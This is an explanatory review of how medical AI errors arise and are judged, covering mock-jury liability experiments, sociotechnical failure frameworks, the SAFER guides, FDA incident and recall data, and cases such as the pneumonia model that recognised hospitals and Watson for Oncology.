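In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American juries choose between experts hired by each side.

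| AI's advice and physician's response | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

*Average rating of the decision's reasonableness, from 1 to 7. Figures from Tobia and colleagues and Tacconelli and colleagues, who print the 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a misprint.*

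In every group, physicians who rejected standard advice got the lowest rating. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, the recent American participants rated accepting and rejecting it about equally, so physicians gained no clear protection by rejecting it and giving the usual treatment.

Physicians who accept and reject the same advice give different doses, so a comparison between them mixes the influence of the dose with that of the AI's advice. The AI's influence is easier to see when the dose stays the same. In 2023, Americans rated a physician who used the standard dose 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if the AI had advised against it, a difference of 0.42 points. In 2020 the difference was 1.22. Tacconelli and colleagues present their results as a replication, and the order of the ratings is the same, but the advantage of agreeing with the AI was only about a third as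 large. Public attitudes may have changed, and some of the change could be because the two studies recruited through different companies.

Nearly all the averages are above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so participants generally thought the physician's decision could have been reasonable even though it harmed the patient. The radiologist who overlooked a flagged bleed fared much worse, perhaps because choosing between doses looks like a matter of judgement, while a bleed on a scan looks, in hindsight, like something he should have seen.

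### Why a doctor might follow advice she doubts

These experiments all begin after a patient has been harmed. A doctor making a decision also has to consider how likely harm is:

chance of being held liable = chance of harm × chance of being held liable if harm occurs

Suppose the endocrinologist sees 1,000 patients with nodules like the one in the *BMJ* example, and 5% of them have cancer. If she overrides the AI every time, 50 patients get a late diagnosis. If they all sued and jurors sided with them as often as in the single-reading version of Bernstein's experiment, she would lose about 37 cases. Recording her own opinion before seeing the AI's output would reduce this to about 26.

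If she always accepts the AI's advice, 950 patients have a needless biopsy. Suppose that 1% of these biopsies cause an injury serious enough to sue over and that jurors side with a fifth of the injured patients. She would lose about two cases. Even if only 1% of the nodules were cancerous, she would lose about seven cases by overriding the AI and about two by accepting its advice.

Apart from the jurors' response to the missed bleed, these figures are invented. They exaggerate the danger of overriding the AI, because many injured patients never sue and thyroid cancers often grow slowly enough for a delay to do little harm. But a doctor who is right about 95 patients in 100 could still be legally safer ordering a biopsy for all of them. The harm from a needless biopsy is usually small and hard to blame on anyone, while after a missed cancer there is a record of the AI's warning.

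### Who remains responsible

Professional bodies give doctors little reassurance that agreeing with an AI will protect them from liability. In *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery*, a paper on the website of the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons, Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues state that the surgeon remains the final decision-maker. A surgeon who follows a flawed recommendation can be negligent if a reasonably prudent surgeon would have recognised the flaw. Courts have already held doctors liable for relying on wrong guidelines or diagnostic software.

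Under this standard, surgeons are most exposed to liability when they accept advice that is obviously wrong. They may have a good defence if hardly any surgeon could have spotted the error, but oversight is also least likely to catch such errors. Hashimoto and colleagues add that developers can be liable for a defective design or for failing to warn users of a product's limits, and that hospitals can be liable for using a system they did not vet or did not monitor. However, disclaimers in a developer's contract with a hospital may shift some of this risk.

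Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors and dentists in legal disputes, also expects clinicians to sign off the AI's output. Its adviser Raj Rattan doubts that this will always make sense. In *Are humans the weakest link in clinical safety?* (2025), which is mainly about dentistry, he argues that clinicians are still essential because AI remains fragile and cannot understand what a patient values. But he thinks that as AI improves, the person checking it could become the main source of error.

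In *When Intuition Meets the Algorithm*, a European review, Basile, Bolcato and colleagues (2026) insist that the orthopaedic surgeon's judgement comes first. But they also expect that surgeons may have to justify departing from an AI's recommendation without fully understanding how it was reached, and that they will need stronger reasons as the software improves. If an AI warned of an infected joint implant and staff did not act in time, the warning in the patient's record could become evidence against them.

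Hospitals need records to find out whether staff catch the AI's errors, but those records could therefore also make staff more reluctant to override it, depending on what they contain. A record showing only that a doctor rejected correct advice looks damning in court. Including her first assessment and the AI's usual error rate would help to explain her decision. If doctors have to give reasons only when they disagree with the AI, agreeing will remain easier.

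### Whether fear of blame changes decisions

None of these studies observed a clinician following bad advice to avoid a lawsuit. The mock-jury experiments show that details such as a first reading without the AI change how people judge the same mistake. They cannot predict how often real patients would win, because real jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the case, and many claims settle before trial. Tobia and colleagues argue that the likely verdict still matters in those claims because it influences the settlement. Basile and colleagues found no relevant court rulings on AI used in orthopaedic decisions with which to compare such predictions.

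Clinicians also respond to what they believe a court would do, but they may be wrong, and many will never have heard of these experiments. Tacconelli and colleagues suggest that malpractice rules may affect clinicians indirectly, through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers. A hospital that requires a written reason for every override could therefore discourage overrides even among doctors who never think about juries.

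Clinicians might not accurately report whether they would give in to this pressure, since what they say about AI can differ from what they do, as it did in Gaube and colleagues' experiment. Liu and Wu's experiment on responsibility involved no real legal risk, so it does not settle the question either. A better test would randomly assign clinicians to work with or without a notice that their overrides will stay in the patient's record and could be used in court. If those who saw the notice accepted more wrong advice, fear of blame would be a likely cause.

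## Sociotechnical models of health technology failure

A malpractice claim depends on whether a particular doctor, developer or hospital was at fault, but some failures have no obvious culprit. A program can produce a correct result and a clinician can respond sensibly to everything she sees, yet the patient can still be harmed because the result reached the clinician too late. Replacing the software or retraining the clinician would not prevent another such delay.

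A sociotechnical model of failure covers software, people, workflow, organisation and rules together. This can help because people tend to look for causes in the part of a hospital they know best. For *Perceptual Gaps Between Clinicians and Technologists on Health Information Technology-Related Errors* (2021), Ndabu, Mulgund and colleagues asked six IT professionals and five clinicians to explain 12 hospital errors from published studies. In one, someone had pasted notes into the wrong patient's record. The clinicians pointed to heavy patient loads, a change of nurses and patients who shared a name, while the IT professionals pointed to poor screen design, a missing warning and too little training.

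Across the 12 errors, the IT professionals mostly blamed technology and proposed technical solutions, while the clinicians blamed people, processes and circumstances. Eleven people are too few to show how common this split is. Both explanations of the pasted notes could be right, since a confusing screen is more dangerous when a busy nurse has two patients with the same name. If so, a hospital that asked only one group would fix only part of the problem.

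### The eight dimensions

Sittig and Singh (2010), in *A new sociotechnical model for studying health information technology*, divide the causes of success and failure into eight dimensions. They had systems such as electronic health records in mind, but all eight apply to diagnostic AI.

| Dimension | What it covers | How diagnostic AI could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and software | Computers, networks and the programs that run on them | A network fault stops scans from reaching the AI |
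| Clinical content | The data, images, medical terms and rules in the system | The AI reads a weight in pounds as kilograms |
| Human–computer interface | What users see, touch and hear | The alert appears on a tab that radiologists rarely open |
| People | Developers, IT staff, clinicians and patients | A temporary doctor does not know what the risk score means |
| Workflow and communication | The steps that get each patient the right care in time | The alert arrives after the patient has gone home |
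| Internal organisation | Policies, procedures, budgets and culture | The hospital has no rule on who must act on an alert |
| External rules and pressures | Laws, regulators and payment | An insurer pays for the first scan but not for the follow-up |
| Measurement and monitoring | Checks on whether the system is available, how staff use it and what effects it has | Nobody counts how many flagged patients receive further tests |

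*Dimensions from Sittig and Singh. The examples are invented.*

The first three dimensions all concern technology. Sittig and Singh separated them because earlier models treated technology as a single item, which made it hard to find the right remedy. If a doctor struggles to enter an order, the cause may be a slow computer, a confusing screen or a badly chosen list of medical terms, and each needs a different fix.

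Each dimension affects the others, so a hospital cannot treat them as stages to check one after another. Sittig and Singh imagine an order-entry system that works on an adult surgical ward but fails in the children's unit nearby. The software may have no doses based on weight, and the unit may have too few computers. The shortage may exist because a committee refused to buy more, and it keeps nurses away from their patients for longer. Someone who examined only the software would find the missing doses but not the committee's decision.

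### Lost monitoring data in a heart unit

On 18 January 2026, the central surveillance system in a heart intensive care unit lost contact with its server twice, at about 11 am and 1 pm. Such systems collect readings from many patients so that staff can spot dangerous heart rhythms early. During both interruptions, the system neither displayed nor stored readings. Staff discovered the loss at 4 pm, when they tried to review the recordings. A specially trained colleague followed the restart instructions, but the command did nothing and the screen froze, so the IT department had to restart the main computer.

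*Health Information Technology–Related Loss of Central Surveillance Data* (Jabin, 2026) analyses an incident report about a failure of ordinary health IT, not an AI error. The report did not confirm any harm to patients, but the missing data made it impossible to rule out.

Jabin's analysis, which uses Sittig and Singh's model, explains why staff took up to five hours to notice the broken connection. The system had no automatic check on its connection (measurement and monitoring), so staff learned of the fault only when they happened to need old data (workflow). The frozen screen did not show what was wrong (interface), and only another department could restart the system (internal organisation). With a warning, staff could have watched their patients more closely until the system was working again, though a backup server might have made the warning unnecessary.

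Jabin recommends automatic alerts for lost connections, but warns that they could worsen alert fatigue in intensive care. A fix in one dimension can therefore cause problems in another.

Diagnostic AI could just as easily fail without anyone noticing. If triage software loses its connection, its list of urgent scans stays empty, as it would if no scans were urgent. On a ward that depends on sepsis alerts, a failed system likewise looks the same as one that has detected no sepsis. Clinicians cannot override advice they never receive, and they may take its absence as reassurance.

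Jabin also applied four other frameworks to the incident and takes their agreement as a sign that the findings are robust. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all five analyses used the same short report, in which investigators had already identified the missing alerts and the dependence on IT staff. The analysis also has an entry for every dimension, even where nothing went wrong, so an entry is not always a cause. For example, the entry for people records that the trained colleague acted correctly.

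### A correct alert that leads to no follow-up

A patient can also come to harm when all the equipment works. In a hypothetical case, a 62-year-old man has a chest scan after a fall, and the AI correctly flags a small nodule in his left lung. The radiologist agrees and recommends another scan in three months. The recommendation is in the last line of the report, below the main finding, "no acute injury".

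By then, the emergency doctor has sent the man home with a letter based on the preliminary report. The final report goes to her inbox after her shift, and she never opens it. The man's family doctor receives only the letter. Fourteen months later, the man coughs up blood and a new scan shows advanced cancer.

The AI and the radiologist were both right, so this scan would count as a success under the formula for team accuracy. An investigator looking for someone to blame would probably settle on the emergency doctor, and the next patient would face the same risks.

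An investigator using the eight dimensions would find much more to change:

- **Hardware and software:** the program that wrote the letter did not update it when the final report arrived.
- **Clinical content:** the recommendation was free text, so no software could track whether anyone had booked the scan.
- **Interface:** the final report looked like every routine result in the inbox.
- **People:** the patient, who had the most reason to act, did not know about the nodule.
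- **Workflow and communication:** the letter went out before the radiologist had finished the report.
- **Internal organisation:** the hospital had not decided which doctor should arrange follow-up.
- **External rules and pressures:** the hospital received payment for scans but not for checking that patients came back.
- **Measurement and monitoring:** nobody compared the number of recommended scans with the number performed.

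Test results are missed like this without AI too. In Sittig and Singh's study of more than 2,500 electronic alerts about abnormal test results, clinicians never acknowledged 10.2% of the imaging alerts. Between 7% and 8% of alerts did not lead to timely follow-up, and this was unrelated to whether a clinician had acknowledged them. Requiring the emergency doctor to click "acknowledge" would therefore probably not have protected this man.

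A simple calculation shows how much depends on what happens after the alert:

share of patients followed up = AI flags the nodule × radiologist agrees × doctor reads the report × doctor books the scan × patient attends

Suppose, using invented figures, the AI flags 90% of dangerous nodules, the radiologist agrees with 95% of those flags, and each of the other three steps succeeds 90% of the time. Then 62 of every 100 patients with a dangerous nodule get a follow-up scan. An AI that flagged every dangerous nodule would raise that number only to 69. If it also flagged many more harmless nodules, and doctors with fuller inboxes read only 80% of the reports, the number would fall back to 62. An AI that finds more dangerous nodules can therefore leave patients no better off if it also changes how doctors work.

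### Feedback loops and gaps in knowledge

Suppose the hospital responds to this case by adding a pop-up that doctors must close for every nodule. Within months, doctors close it without reading it, and radiologists stop mentioning the smallest nodules to spare their colleagues the pop-ups. The IT department then raises the alert threshold. An analysis of the eight dimensions done only once, just after the incident, would have missed these changes.

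In 2007, Harrison, Koppel and Bar-Lev introduced a model of how clinical work and new technology affect each other. Harrison and Koppel's later chapter on the model, *Interactive Sociotechnical Analysis*, explains that new technology changes how clinicians work, which changes how they use the technology and sometimes leads to its redesign. They therefore study what clinicians actually do with a system as well as what its designers intended. This happened at Penda Health's clinics, where staff complained about trivial red alerts and managers changed the thresholds.

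Harrison and Koppel limited their framework to five types of interaction because they think a framework is more useful with few categories, but this makes it less detailed. It is well suited to finding out why doctors began to ignore a pop-up, while Sittig and Singh's is more helpful for deciding whether to change the screen, the data or the network.

Macrae's SOTEC framework adds an organisation's knowledge and values to the causes of failure. SOTEC stands for structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (concerning knowledge) and cultural sources of risk. Macrae first developed the framework from 48 public reports on a fatal 2018 collision involving an Uber self-driving car. *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) extended it to healthcare through 40 interviews with 35 people who developed, used, managed or regulated AI in England.

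| Source of risk | One pattern that Macrae describes | How it might appear in the nodule case |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Linked failures spread quickly, with few chances to intervene | The incomplete letter also prevents the family doctor from acting |
| Organisational | Staff lack information about what an automated system is doing | Nobody can see that the alert is still unresolved |
| Technological | A technical feature hides a danger | The report's layout puts "no acute injury" above the nodule |
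| Epistemic | Activity grows faster than the ability to learn from it | The hospital extends the AI to more scanners before it knows what happened to the first patients |
| Cultural | Staff concentrate on narrow public measures of performance | Managers publish the AI's detection rate and ignore the follow-up rate |

*The right-hand column applies Macrae's patterns to the hypothetical case.*

Sittig and Singh's model includes culture and monitoring, but a hospital could have policies on both and still expand its use of AI faster than it learns from mistakes. SOTEC makes this problem harder to overlook. It also covers what people do to counter each risk, so an investigator could ask why other patients with nodules did get their scans. Perhaps one secretary had been checking the reports on her own initiative, which nobody would discover until she left.

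The interviews took place between August 2019 and August 2021, before doctors could consult today's chatbots. About half the participants worked in regulation or national standard-setting. The interviews also cannot show how often AI fails.

### Explaining failures and predicting them

A serious criticism of all these models is that they classify failures after the event but predict little. Almost any failure in a hospital involves software, a person and a policy, so the models fit almost any failure and give little reason to expect one outcome more than another.

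Sittig and Singh suggest that their sociotechnical model might have predicted some of the problems with a British programme of shared summary records, but they wrote this after an evaluation had described those problems. They also believe that a small change can have a small effect in some conditions and a large one in others, which would make precise forecasts very difficult.

The results also depend on who does the classifying. Ndabu and colleagues' two groups looked at the same errors but mostly chose different dimensions, and Jabin accepts that another analyst might have emphasised other causes. A hospital's choice of remedy could therefore depend on whom it asked to investigate.

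PSQH's *Health IT Safety* objects that models such as Sittig and Singh's cover only health IT, which is just one part of care. Their categories might therefore leave out a patient who misses a follow-up scan because he cannot afford time off work.

*Implementing artificial intelligence in Canadian primary care* (Darcel, Upshaw and colleagues, 2023) drew on discussions with 48 patients, clinicians and health leaders when AI was still new in that setting. Bias and unequal access formed one of its four main themes, but neither has its own dimension in Sittig and Singh's model. A hospital could work through all eight of the model's dimensions without asking whether its AI misses more cancers in some groups of patients than in others.

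These are good reasons not to treat the models as forecasts. But even without knowing which failure will happen next, a hospital can check whether staff would get a warning if a server went down.

### Checking in advance with the SAFER guides

The SAFER guides turn the eight dimensions into checks that a hospital can make before anyone comes to harm. In the original plan, *Safety Assurance Factors for Electronic Health Record Resilience (SAFER)*, Singh, Ash and Sittig (2013) proposed developing items under each dimension for nine risky areas, including test results and computer downtime. Under hardware and software, for example, a hospital would check that it had backups for its most important equipment. The first guides appeared in 2014.

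The 2025 edition has eight guides instead of nine and 88 recommendations instead of 147. Sittig, Flanagan and colleagues (2025) report in *Revisions to the Safety Assurance Factors for Electronic Health Record Resilience* that it also adds advice on using AI in clinical care. A team from different parts of the hospital rates how fully the hospital has implemented each recommendation and plans what to do next.

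The guide on test results might have led the hospital in the nodule example to decide who handles a report that arrives after the patient has left. It is less certain that the guides would have helped the heart unit. One covers downtime planning, but all of them concern electronic health records, so a team might not have thought to include a separate surveillance system.

Since 2022, hospitals in a federal Medicare programme have had to confirm every year that they have reviewed the guides. A hospital could meet this requirement without acting on any of their recommendations.

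Sittig and colleagues also suggest a way to summarise the ratings, which a hospital should use with care. Each rating covers a range, such as 91% to 100% for "fully implemented", and the hospital averages the midpoints. If it had fully implemented nine of a guide's ten recommendations and not started on the other, it would score:

(9 × 95.5% + 1 × 0%) / 10 = 86%

That looks reassuring even if the missing recommendation is the one that would have got the man with the nodule his scan.

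The evidence that the guides reduce harm comes from studies of individual recommendations, not of the guides as a whole. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* cites evidence that displaying patients' photographs in the record reduces the risk of placing an order for the wrong person. Earlier editions of the guides advised hospitals to let staff open only one patient's record at a time, but a large randomised trial found that this did not reduce wrong-patient errors, and the 2025 edition leaves it out.

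Many other recommendations have never been tested this way. Sittig and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for many of them is weaker than they would like, and the new edition grades it. "Strong" evidence means that trials or other large studies have linked a practice to better safety. Expert consensus alone can be enough for a "medium" grade, and common practice at successful hospitals can be enough for a "low" one. Some recommendations are labeled "required" because a law or regulation mandates something similar, but this label doesn't indicate how well they work.

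The 2013 plan excluded true validation of the guides from the project, and Sittig and colleagues describe revising the guides without measuring their effect on patients. A direct test would be difficult now that so many American hospitals have to review the guides. Researchers could compare hospitals that follow most of the recommendations with hospitals that follow few, but the first group probably also has more money and staff. Counting incident reports could also mislead, because a hospital that improves its monitoring will discover more failures. If the heart unit had installed an alert for lost connections, its staff might have reported more interruptions the following year even if the system had become more reliable.

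## Incident reports and documented failures

The largest public collection of incident reports on medical devices, including those that use AI, is the FDA's Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database (MAUDE). *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes how reports are submitted. Manufacturers must report, usually within 30 days, any death or serious injury that their device may have caused, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it recurred. Importers and hospitals also have reporting duties, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

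Somebody has to notice a problem and tell the manufacturer, which then investigates and decides whether it meets the FDA's definition of a reportable event. Most published reports therefore give the manufacturer's account of what happened.

### Why the reports cannot give an error rate

The number of reports about a device depends on much more than how often it is wrong:

reports = uses × error rate × share of errors noticed × share of noticed errors reported

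Suppose, using invented figures, that one program reads a million scans and is wrong about 1% of them, while another reads 10,000 and is wrong about 10%. If staff notice and report one error in 100, the first program produces 100 reports and the second only 10, although the second is ten times as likely to be wrong. MAUDE contains the number of reports, but not the number of scans read, the error rate, the share of errors that staff notice, or the share of those that they report. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension*, a study of a treatment that does not involve AI, says it could not calculate rates or compare products because the number of procedures was missing. It also warns of stimulated reporting, in which publicity, for example, prompts people to report more. Careful checking can raise the count too, because staff who check the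 AI's suggestions find more errors to report than staff who accept them all.

The cause of an event is also often unclear. Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. None gave the location of the event, and about a third lacked its date. Two reports, both about a blood glucose monitor, were labeled "death", but the written accounts gave no reason to blame the device for either. In another case, software that assesses blood flow in the heart's arteries wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer blamed a human analyst's mistake, but the database lists the event as an injury involving the device.

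Researchers struggle to find incident reports that involve AI. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found that most regulators' databases do not label devices as using AI. A product's name can change from one country to another, and its approval, incidents and recalls may be in separate databases. Ong, Kale and colleagues tried to sort reports with language-processing software, but it was not accurate enough.

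### What 266 reports described

An Australian team published the first systematic analysis of these reports in 2023. They found 266 events from 2015 to 2021 that involved machine-learning devices. Two researchers independently coded each report for its consequences and its main cause, and a third helped settle any disagreements.

| Where the problem arose | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The device could not capture data | 203 | A scanner stopped in the middle of an examination |
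| The device captured faulty data | 15 | Part of an image was missing |
| The device's software | 28 | A false all-clear on a heart artery after a heart attack |
| The user's settings or handling | 11 | A user moved a radiotherapy target by accident |
| Use for the wrong purpose | 7 | Patients used a heart-rhythm monitor to rule out a heart attack |
| The display of results | 1 | The screen froze |

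*The published categories add up to 265 of the 266 reports.*

Problems with input data made up 82% of the reports, and algorithm errors about 9% (25 of the 28 software problems). But 184 of the 266 reports concerned a single model of mammography machine, mostly because of mechanical faults. Input problems account for about 40% of the other reports. In Babic and colleagues' sample, two products, the glucose monitor and a system that identifies bacteria, accounted for 594 of the 943 reports. The percentages in both analyses therefore reflect a few products more than medical AI in general.

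The Australian team found that 43 events harmed a patient. In 23 of these, the harm was extra exposure to X-rays, usually because a scan had to be repeated. Problems with use led to harm in 10 of 18 cases (56%), compared with 33 of 248 (13%) for problems with the device. A manufacturer has to report a malfunction that could have injured someone, but a harmless mistake by a user may never reach the database. The use problems in the database are therefore likely to be the serious ones, so these figures do not show that problems with use are four times as dangerous as problems with the device.

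Five of the reports of incorrect use described people who had a heart attack while their home monitor showed a normal rhythm. The device was not designed to detect heart attacks, and a normal rhythm does not rule one out. One of the five said he had delayed seeking help because of the result, an omission error by a patient rather than a clinician. The published list of harms includes no clear case of a clinician who accepted a wrong diagnosis from the software.

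### Recalls

Newer studies have looked at recalls, in which a manufacturer corrects a device or takes it off the market. A 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, as reported by MedTech Dive, linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls happened within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was diagnostic or measurement errors.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 devices. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one. The gap was much smaller after adjustment for other differences. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, the estimated risk of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely.

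In Ren and colleagues' data, 12 of the 43 recalled devices had at least one report of a use-related problem. This does not establish their further claim that such problems most often triggered recalls, because the manufacturer may have recalled the device for another reason. Widely used devices also tend to collect more reports of every kind.

### The pneumonia model that recognised the hospital

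In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a model on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

In the training data, reports indicated pneumonia on 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH's. The researchers found that a model could identify which hospital an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, using the image alone. One clue was the marker that shows the left or right side of the body. A model could therefore score well partly by recognising Mount Sinai's X-rays and rating them as more likely to show pneumonia.

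The AUC, which compares random pairs of patients with and without the disease, makes this strategy look better than it is. In the combined data, about 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. A program that knew only the hospital would rank the pair correctly whenever the patients fitted that pattern, and would have to guess whenever both came from the same place:

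AUC from the hospital alone ≈ (0.91 × 0.80) + ½ × (0.91 × 0.20 + 0.09 × 0.80) ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues tested such a program, and its AUC was 0.861 without looking at the lungs at all.

The researchers then tested this explanation by selecting training images so that pneumonia was either equally common at both hospitals or ten times as common at one. Training with the tenfold difference improved results on new images from the same two hospitals, but not on images from Indiana.

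The combined model did about as well in Indiana as it had within either training hospital, where its AUC was 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH). The misleading figure was the 0.931. People often retell this study inaccurately as the story of a model that worked at one hospital and failed elsewhere. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, which summarises an article by the legal scholar W. Nicholson Price, does so too. Models trained at only one of the two hospitals did get worse at the other. For instance, the AUC of the Mount Sinai model fell from 0.802 to 0.717.

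A radiologist could not have discovered any of this from one X-ray and its score. She would have needed the model's accuracy at each hospital and the share of patients with pneumonia in the training data, which the researchers had because they built the model. Price argues that clinicians have neither the time nor the knowledge to catch such flaws. The study documents a hazard but no harm to patients, because it used stored images and no patient's care depended on the results.

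### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended treatments for cancer patients, and IBM said in 2018 that 230 hospitals used its products. That July, the news site STAT reported on slides that a senior IBM doctor had presented internally in 2017. According to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018), the slides included customers' complaints that the recommendations were often inaccurate and conflicted with national guidelines. In one example, Watson suggested a drug for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug carried a warning against use in patients with serious bleeding.

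According to the documents, the problem was that Watson had been trained on a small number of invented cases, with treatments chosen by one or two doctors, instead of on large numbers of real patients. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, which helped to train it, confirmed the use of invented cases but defended it because records of past patients can reflect outdated treatment. IBM said it had since improved the software through 11 releases.

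An oncologist could have caught the bleeding example easily, as the physicians in the Imperial College simulation caught most of the extreme doses. A plausible treatment that only reflected another doctor's preference would have been much harder to notice. Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, STAT report finds* says IBM executives had repeatedly told customers that the advice came from real patient data. A doctor who believed this might have taken Watson's agreement as support from many patients' records, when it was closer to one colleague's second opinion.

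Some doctors noticed that the advice was poor. One at Jupiter Hospital in Florida told IBM the hospital could not use the product for most cases. The public learned of these complaints because someone gave STAT the slides.

Harm to patients has not been established. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed that the unsafe recommendations came from system tests and that no actual patient had received them. Fortune (2018) reported that no patients were harmed, and Becker's reported that none had died. None of these accounts describes anyone following up with patients to check.

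### Navigation in sinus surgery

The third case involves a tool that guides surgery rather than diagnosing patients, but a surgeon who trusts a wrong display can also do permanent damage. The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that the software now used machine learning. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News, covers what followed.

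In about the three years before the change, the FDA received eight reports about the device, one of which involved an injury. Afterwards, it received at least 100, including reports of injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of the injury reports, the system allegedly misled surgeons about where their instruments were. Cerebrospinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two other patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

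The rise from roughly 3 reports a year to 25 is a good reason to investigate. But the number of reports would have risen just as much if surgeons had used the system nine times as often and the rate of problems had stayed the same, and Reuters does not report the number of operations. It is also unclear whether AI was involved. Acclarent described the machine learning as identifying parts of the anatomy and calculating a path between two points that the surgeon chooses. Tracking an instrument's position may be a separate function.

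The two patients who had strokes are suing in Texas. One lawsuit claims that the device was arguably safer before Acclarent added AI, and that the company aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence that the device or its AI caused any injury. Reuters could not verify the claims, and both cases were still open when it published its investigation in February 2026. The same surgeon performed both operations, so the two strokes are not independent evidence about the device.

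If the display was wrong, only the surgeon could have noticed during the operation, perhaps because it did not match what he saw. A patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". Those records are under a court order, and Reuters could not review them. A surgeon in that position would need a second way to confirm the instrument's location before continuing. One of the patients has spoken publicly about recovering from the stroke, so the main dispute is over its cause.

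### Why accepted advice rarely leads to a report

Reported errors tend to be easy to see. Reuters found a report that prenatal ultrasound software had mislabelled parts of the fetus, a mistake that anyone who knows the anatomy can recognise on the screen. But the most worrying errors in the experiments were those that clinicians did not recognise.

Taib and colleagues' experiment shows how such errors could be missing from the database. Readers found about 39% of the cancers that the software had left unmarked. In a clinic, a radiologist who found one of these would recall the woman and probably not think to file a report, since nothing bad had happened. Nobody would know about the other 61% until the cancer appeared, perhaps years later, and even then a report would be possible only if someone checked what the software had shown on the old mammogram. The Australian team found 11 near misses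 among their 266 reports, although near misses are probably far more common than injuries.

Some errors do not fit the FDA's definition of a malfunction. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. Poor calibration shows only across many patients, so that case alone is no reason to file a report. Researchers found the weaknesses of Epic's sepsis model by analysing thousands of hospital stays.

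Reviews that begin with an injured patient may also make some errors easier to see than others. A correct warning that a radiologist dismissed may still be in the record, but if the software missed the cancer and the radiologist agreed, the record may contain only a normal report. Such reviews could therefore make it seem that clinicians override AI too often, even in a hospital where they more often accept its mistakes.

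Incident reports reveal dangers that the experiments leave out, such as broken scanners, wrong settings and patients who misunderstand what a device can do, but to find bad advice that clinicians accepted, someone has to review ordinary cases. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, describe such a review at 16 Kenyan clinics that used a language model. Reviewers judged that the model had given actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 visits, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final record. Some of the clinicians in those 67 cases may have planned the same treatment before they saw the advice. The later randomised trial in Kenya reported no serious adverse event related to its AI tool.

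## How much checking a referral and an operation need

A clinician who accepts wrong advice may still have time to correct the mistake. A needless referral usually causes the patient a few weeks of anxiety, but she can lose part of a lung in a needless operation. Hospitals do not have enough experts to check every recommendation thoroughly, so they have to choose which to check most carefully. The American Medical Association (AMA) advises that oversight of healthcare AI should be in proportion to the harm the AI might cause. This is sensible, but the guidance does not give hospitals a way to compare one decision with another.

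How much checking a decision needs depends largely on how severe the harm from an error would be and how much of it would remain after someone discovered the error. It also depends on how long the team has before it must act and how many later steps could reveal the mistake before it does damage. These factors do not always go together. An overdose of noradrenaline can kill within the hour, but a nurse who notices in time can turn down the pump. A surgeon cannot put back a healthy lobe of lung, but usually has weeks to confirm the diagnosis before removing it. The chance of later correction depends on the hospital as well as the treatment, since a team that operated without a biopsy would lose its best chance to find a mistake.

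### The probability that justifies acting

Pauker and Kassirer provided a way to compare such decisions in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Their starting point is that a doctor should treat when the expected benefit to patients who have the disease outweighs the expected harm to those who do not. Let q be the probability that the patient has the disease, B the benefit of treating a sick person, and H the harm of treating a healthy one. Treatment is worthwhile when q·B is greater than (1 − q)·H, which is the same as:

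q > H / (H + B)

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) explain in *The threshold model revisited* that B is a net benefit. It compares a sick person who has the treatment, including its side effects, with a sick person who does not. The formula also works for decisions other than treatment. For example, *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* applies the same kind of model to any healthcare intervention, including a diagnostic test.

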